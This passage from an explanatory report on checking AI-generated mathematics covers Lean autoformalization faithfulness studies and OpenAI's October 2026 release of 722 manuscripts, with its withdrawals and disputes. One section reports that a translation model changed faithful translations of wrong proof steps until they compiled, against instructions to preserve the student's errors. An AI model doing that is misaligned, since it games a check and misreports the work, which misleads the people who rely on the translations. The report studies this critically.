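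None of these figures measures how reliably Pistis judges an unfamiliar proof. The paper gives examples of acceptance and refutation, but no rates of false passes or false alarms. Pistis's strongest safeguard is the human expert who checks the translations, which would be hard to provide for large numbers of AI-generated proofs. Euclid's geometry is also an unusually favourable subject, with short sentences, explicit citations and few axioms. Even so, Pistis could not handle seven propositions in Book III because its axioms could not express concepts such as the length of an arc.

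### How often translations change the claim

LeanSide measures silent repair most directly. Experts judged that the tool had unfaithfully translated 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 wrong steps (19%). In 12 cases, the tool had corrected a small mistake, such as a missing transpose in a matrix product. Lean rejected the faithful translation because the matrices' dimensions were incompatible, and the model changed it until it compiled, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning, including any mistakes.

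A translation can therefore compile but misstate the theorem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates this with the theorem that a continuous function f on a nonempty compact set has a maximum, meaning that some x in the set satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y in the set. A translation also compiles if it is written as "for every y there is an x such that f(y) ≤ f(x)", but this version is trivially true whether or not f has a maximum, because x can be y itself.

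In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured such errors on 227 statements from university textbooks. A GPT-5.2 agent with access to Lean's error messages produced 198 translations that compiled. Two model judges rejected 67 of these, and human reviewers confirmed that 54 were unfaithful, so at least 27% of the compiling translations were wrong. One of the unfaithful translations was of a statement about a set of matrices closed under products and inverses. Lean's library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the translation also covered the set containing only the zero matrix, for which the textbook's conclusion is false.

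Lean's error messages helped GPT-5.2 produce more translations that the judges accepted as faithful, but also more that compiled and failed the faithfulness test. Without tools, 54 of its translations compiled and the judges accepted 45. With error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The number that compiled but failed the test rose from 9 to 76.

Newer models appear to do much better. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each translated more than 94% of the statements into code that compiled, without tools. GPT-5.2 judged the translations and rejected 25 of Astra's and 29 of Opus 5.5's. A review by Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol found only one real error among Astra's rejected translations and three among Opus 5.5's, or 0.5% and 1.4% of the translations that compiled. These are minimum rates, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted. Opus 5.5 also helped review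 its own work, and both it and Astra may have seen the textbooks during training.

Most of the textbook statements were correct, so these low rates may not apply to wrong steps in a proof, where LeanSide's translations were about eleven times as likely to be unfaithful. A direct test would give a model steps with known errors and count how many of the errors remain in the translation. *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2026) uses a related method, changing one number in a problem and checking whether the Lean version contains the new number.

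## OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, mostly the work of a model it had not named or released. Lean had checked the main results of fewer than half of them. Mathematicians had to look for mistakes in the rest by reading them.

### What OpenAI published

The manuscripts form 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences, supporting arguments and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The manuscripts came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. In most cases, a single agent worked from a single prompt, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation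 per result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

The table takes the shares of problems that OpenAI claims to have solved from *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) and the number of formalized results from *‘Pure insanity’* (Signal Desk, 2026).

| Quantity | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems given to the model | About 4,000 |
| Families of results published | 372 |
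| Problems fully solved, according to OpenAI | 63% of 372 (about 234) |
| Problems solved in special cases, according to OpenAI | 27% of 372 (about 100) |
| Manuscripts published | 722 |
| Manuscripts left after three withdrawals | 719 |
| Main results formalized in Lean | 300 (42% of 719) |

That leaves 419 manuscripts whose main result has no complete Lean proof. Leech and colleagues divide 372 by 4,000 to get a rate of about 9%, and note that an earlier OpenAI announcement implied 45%. The model's success rate may be higher than 9%, because it may have solved problems that OpenAI left out. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it considered significant enough. But counting only full solutions would lower the rate, since many of the 372 are partial.

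The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in theoretical computer science, and an answer to a question about operator algebras from the 1940s. None of them settles any of the remaining Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize.

OpenAI had followed a stricter practice two months earlier, in August, when it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each of the ten results came with a proof that a machine could recheck.

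### The sign error and the three withdrawals

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on October 7. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript.

A mistake in a construction can spread from one manuscript to another. In an invented example, manuscript A is meant to construct a real number x with x² + 1 = 0, but it mistakenly has a minus sign in place of the plus and gives x = 1. Manuscript B then begins, "Let x be the real number from A, whose square is −1," and derives a theorem from it. The theorem is about a number that doesn't exist, but every step in B may follow from the one before, and a referee who reads only B will find nothing wrong.

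Accounts differ on who found the error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing *Scientific American*, credits outside experts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said it discovered the problems in an internal audit. Both may be true if an expert's report prompted the audit, or if outside experts and OpenAI found the error independently. If an internal audit could find the error within a day, OpenAI could probably have found it before publication.

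The reports of the withdrawals do not mention a Lean proof for any of the three manuscripts, and there was probably none. Lean's kernel would have rejected a faithful translation of the faulty argument. If it had accepted a different proof of the same statement, OpenAI would have had good reason to replace the argument instead of withdrawing the manuscript.

OpenAI revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer hypotheses and dependencies, and one outdated citation. An outdated citation is harmless, but a missing hypothesis can mean the theorem was false as first stated. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in research mathematics. OpenAI records each correction as a new version and keeps the old one public, so readers can see what changed.

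### Results that depend on other new results

The release contains longer chains of dependence. One manuscript concerns a version of Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for an algorithm that decides whether an equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication has a solution. For example, y² = x³ − 2 has the solution x = 3, y = 5. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide this for every such equation if the solutions must be whole numbers. The manuscript claims to settle the same question when the solutions can be fractions. Leech and colleagues report that its 62-page proof relies on two other manuscripts in the release, neither of which anyone had confirmed at the time.

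Suppose each of the three proofs has a 95% chance of being correct and their errors are independent. The chance that all three are correct is then 0.95³, or about 86%. If each proof has an 80% chance, it is about 51%. A referee who verifies all 62 pages removes the doubt about only one of the proofs, which raises the chance to at most 90% in the first case and 64% in the second.

Researchers outside OpenAI have also started to rely on the release. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a summary of a *Financial Times* article from late November, quotes the number theorist Dongryul Kim on OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture. Kim said the result had simplified his work by removing some technical difficulties, but he did not know whether anybody understood the proof, which was still unverified. Anyone who uses such a result can protect later readers by stating it as an assumption, as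 Douglas did with the physics in his Lean theorems.

### Reading a Lean-checked result: the zeta function

One of the formalized results concerns the Riemann zeta function. For a complex number s with real part greater than 1, it is the infinite sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and mathematicians have a standard way to extend it to every other s except 1. The values of s at which ζ(s) = 0 determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, all of them lie in the strip where the real part of s is between 0 and 1, and their positions are symmetric about 1/2. The Riemann hypothesis states that they all have real part exactly 1/2.

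The 199-page manuscript claims that no zero has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the result excludes a quarter of the strip. Earlier results excluded only a sliver that narrows as the imaginary part grows. The new result implies that the usual estimate for the number of primes below x is wrong by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10⁸⁰, that bound is roughly 10⁷⁰, whereas the Riemann hypothesis would give roughly 10⁴⁰.

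A reader who trusts Lean only has to check the formal statement, which Leech and colleagues report is nine lines long, instead of 199 pages. The reader has to check that those lines express the claim, because several similar statements would be worth much less.

| Statement, for every complex number s | What a Lean proof of it would establish |
|---|---|
| If the real part of s is above 7/8, then ζ(s) ≠ 0 | The claimed result |
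| If the real part of s is at least 1, then ζ(s) ≠ 0 | A theorem that mathematicians proved in 1896 |
| If the real part of s is above 7/8 and the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ζ(s) ≠ 0 | Nothing new, because the extra assumption already implies the conclusion |
| If the real part of s is above 7/8, then Z(s) ≠ 0, where Z is a function defined in the same file | The claimed result only if Z is the zeta function |

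The definitions need the same attention. The nine lines use `riemannZeta` from Lean's library Mathlib. Other people wrote this definition for other purposes, so a model could not have shaped it to make this theorem easy. Readers should still know the definition's conventions. The zeta function is infinite at s = 1, but a Lean function must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns it a value of about −0.98 there. Because this is not zero, the statement also holds at s = 1. A theorem about algorithms may need new definitions of running time or of approximate solutions, and someone has to read every one of them.

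As with Douglas's theorems, the reader has to check both the statement and the `#print axioms` list for assumptions. The list should contain only Lean's built-in logical axioms.

Finally, the reader has to compare the formal theorem with the manuscript's claims. The manuscript also claims the 7/8 bound for Dirichlet L-functions, a large class of related functions, and draws conclusions about primes. A formal theorem about `riemannZeta` alone wouldn't establish any of the claims about L-functions. A person also edited this manuscript for readability, according to The Free Press Journal, and the Lean proof doesn't verify the edited explanation.

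Leech and colleagues report that someone outside OpenAI has repeated the Lean check. But they add that, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed in general that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

OpenAI's best-known result had a mismatch between its Lean code and its paper. On September 8, 2026, the company announced that the same model had solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The problem asks whether the equations always have well-behaved solutions. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that the model took about 88 hours to find its solution and another 17 to formalize and verify it.

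A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared the two versions and found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but mathematicians still have to check by hand any step of the paper they want to reuse.

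Mathematicians also objected to how OpenAI had obtained and announced the result. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. More than 8,000 mathematicians signed a statement that criticized the company for rushing out the result without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, feared that mathematicians would stop sharing promising ideas, because even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026).

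On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who by then worked at Anthropic, announced a stronger solution of their own. If it is correct, it will presumably confirm OpenAI's answer.

### Manuscripts without a Lean proof

There is no such shortcut for the 419 unformalized manuscripts. A mistake can be anywhere, so a referee has to follow the whole argument and the results it uses. First Proof used 30 referees for 39 short solutions. At that rate, these manuscripts would need more than 300 referees, even if none was longer than 12 pages.

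Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. He expected it would take time for the results to be accepted. Even choosing what to read takes work, because the list of abstracts alone runs to about 40 pages.

The quality of the writing varies. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI slop" and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had sent them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile had a better impression of the papers he looked at and thought they gave more credit to other mathematicians. In Information Age, Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved. He could not understand the paper and said that, as a journal editor,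 he would have thrown it away.

Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about some of the results, and it called at least one of the most prominent "a serious hallucination". That should lower confidence only slightly, because a model may reject a correct argument if the writing is too hard to follow. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the manuscripts without a Lean proof.

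### Corrections and confirmations by December

At the end of November 2026, press reports still listed three withdrawals and attributed them to the single sign error. The count of 14 revisions dates from the first days after the release. Both counts are from October, so they may leave out later corrections.

Seventeen of the 722 manuscripts, about 2.4%, were changed. That figure covers only the errors people found in roughly two days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers, so it is not an error rate. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

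No comparable count of independent confirmations appears to exist. The zeta result has the best support. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He released 17 million lines of Lean code but no paper. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that a group of independent mathematicians then ran the proof through several Lean checkers, which accepted every step. Under the hypothesis, every zero in the strip has real part 1/2, so none can have a real part above 7/8. The proof therefore confirms OpenAI's claim about the zeta function by a separate route. It does not confirm the 199-page argument or cover the Dirichlet L-functions, which would need a more general hypothesis.

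By the end of November, at least one number theorist had found the Hodge result useful, but nobody had verified it.

### The dispute over publishing before checking

OpenAI says it published the manuscripts to advance human knowledge. It describes them as raw research data, not polished articles, and warns that results without a Lean proof may contain errors. According to Fakti.bg, a company representative said it had released about half of the results without full verification. OpenAI has promised to add formalizations, withdraw whatever it can't repair, and pay for workshops and conferences on the major results.

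OpenAI also had reason to expect criticism if it waited. On September 21, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, it announced that the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems but didn't say which. Some mathematicians complained that they could not assess claims without proofs.

OpenAI set up the advisory group in that title, an independent panel at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. On September 29 the panel published recommendations for AI companies. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, it advised them to publish results promptly, disclose the model, the prompts and the computing power, and not turn the results into marketing. OpenAI published quickly, estimated the computing effort and gave the number of problems attempted, but it did not name the model. *Scientific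 American* reported that OpenAI had not published the prompts, whereas Leech and colleagues found prompts for ten of the proofs.

According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the panel also advised companies not to test advanced mathematical problems on internal models at all, which OpenAI did not follow. The panel was concerned about a two-tier system in which companies with private models advance faster than everyone else and shut mathematicians out of their own subject.

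Some mathematicians welcomed the release. Michael Douglas said it marked the start of a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes result. *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026), a *New York Times* article reprinted in *The Straits Times*, reports Alex Kontorovich's remark that a human who had done this would instantly receive a Fields Medal.

Others objected to the volume. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of about 750 mathematicians who pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, called the release a show of power instead of scholarship and urged colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Townsend proposed only that the Lean-verified manuscripts be announced first. Mathematicians would then have had 300 results for which they needed to check only the statements and definitions. This would have kept most of the benefit and avoided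 most of the risk of errors, but the papers would have been no easier to understand.

Any specialist could check the manuscripts in October's mass release, but OpenAI withheld the 1,147-page proof of a result that it announced on October 26. It said that its model had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. This protects other researchers from relying on a wrong proof, but also prevents them from helping to find any mistakes.

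Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems that its model failed to solve. He regards this as a basic part of open science. The number of failures also affects how much readers should trust the successes. Suppose a model correctly solves 300 problems out of 4,000 and produces wrong proofs for the other 3,700. If 2% of the wrong proofs pass the company's internal checks, the company will publish 74 of them alongside the 300 correct ones, and about one published proof in five will be wrong. If the model had attempted only 600 problems and solved the same 300, only 6 wrong proofs would pass, or about one in fifty of those published.

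These figures are invented, and a model that reports having no proof for most of the problems it fails to solve would do much better. To replace them with real figures, outsiders would need to know how often the model offered a proof that OpenAI later rejected, and where the problems came from. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* that some of the questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably generated them. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about whether it had. A problem that no person has worked on may be much easier than a famous one, so solving it is weaker evidence that the model's next proof will be right.
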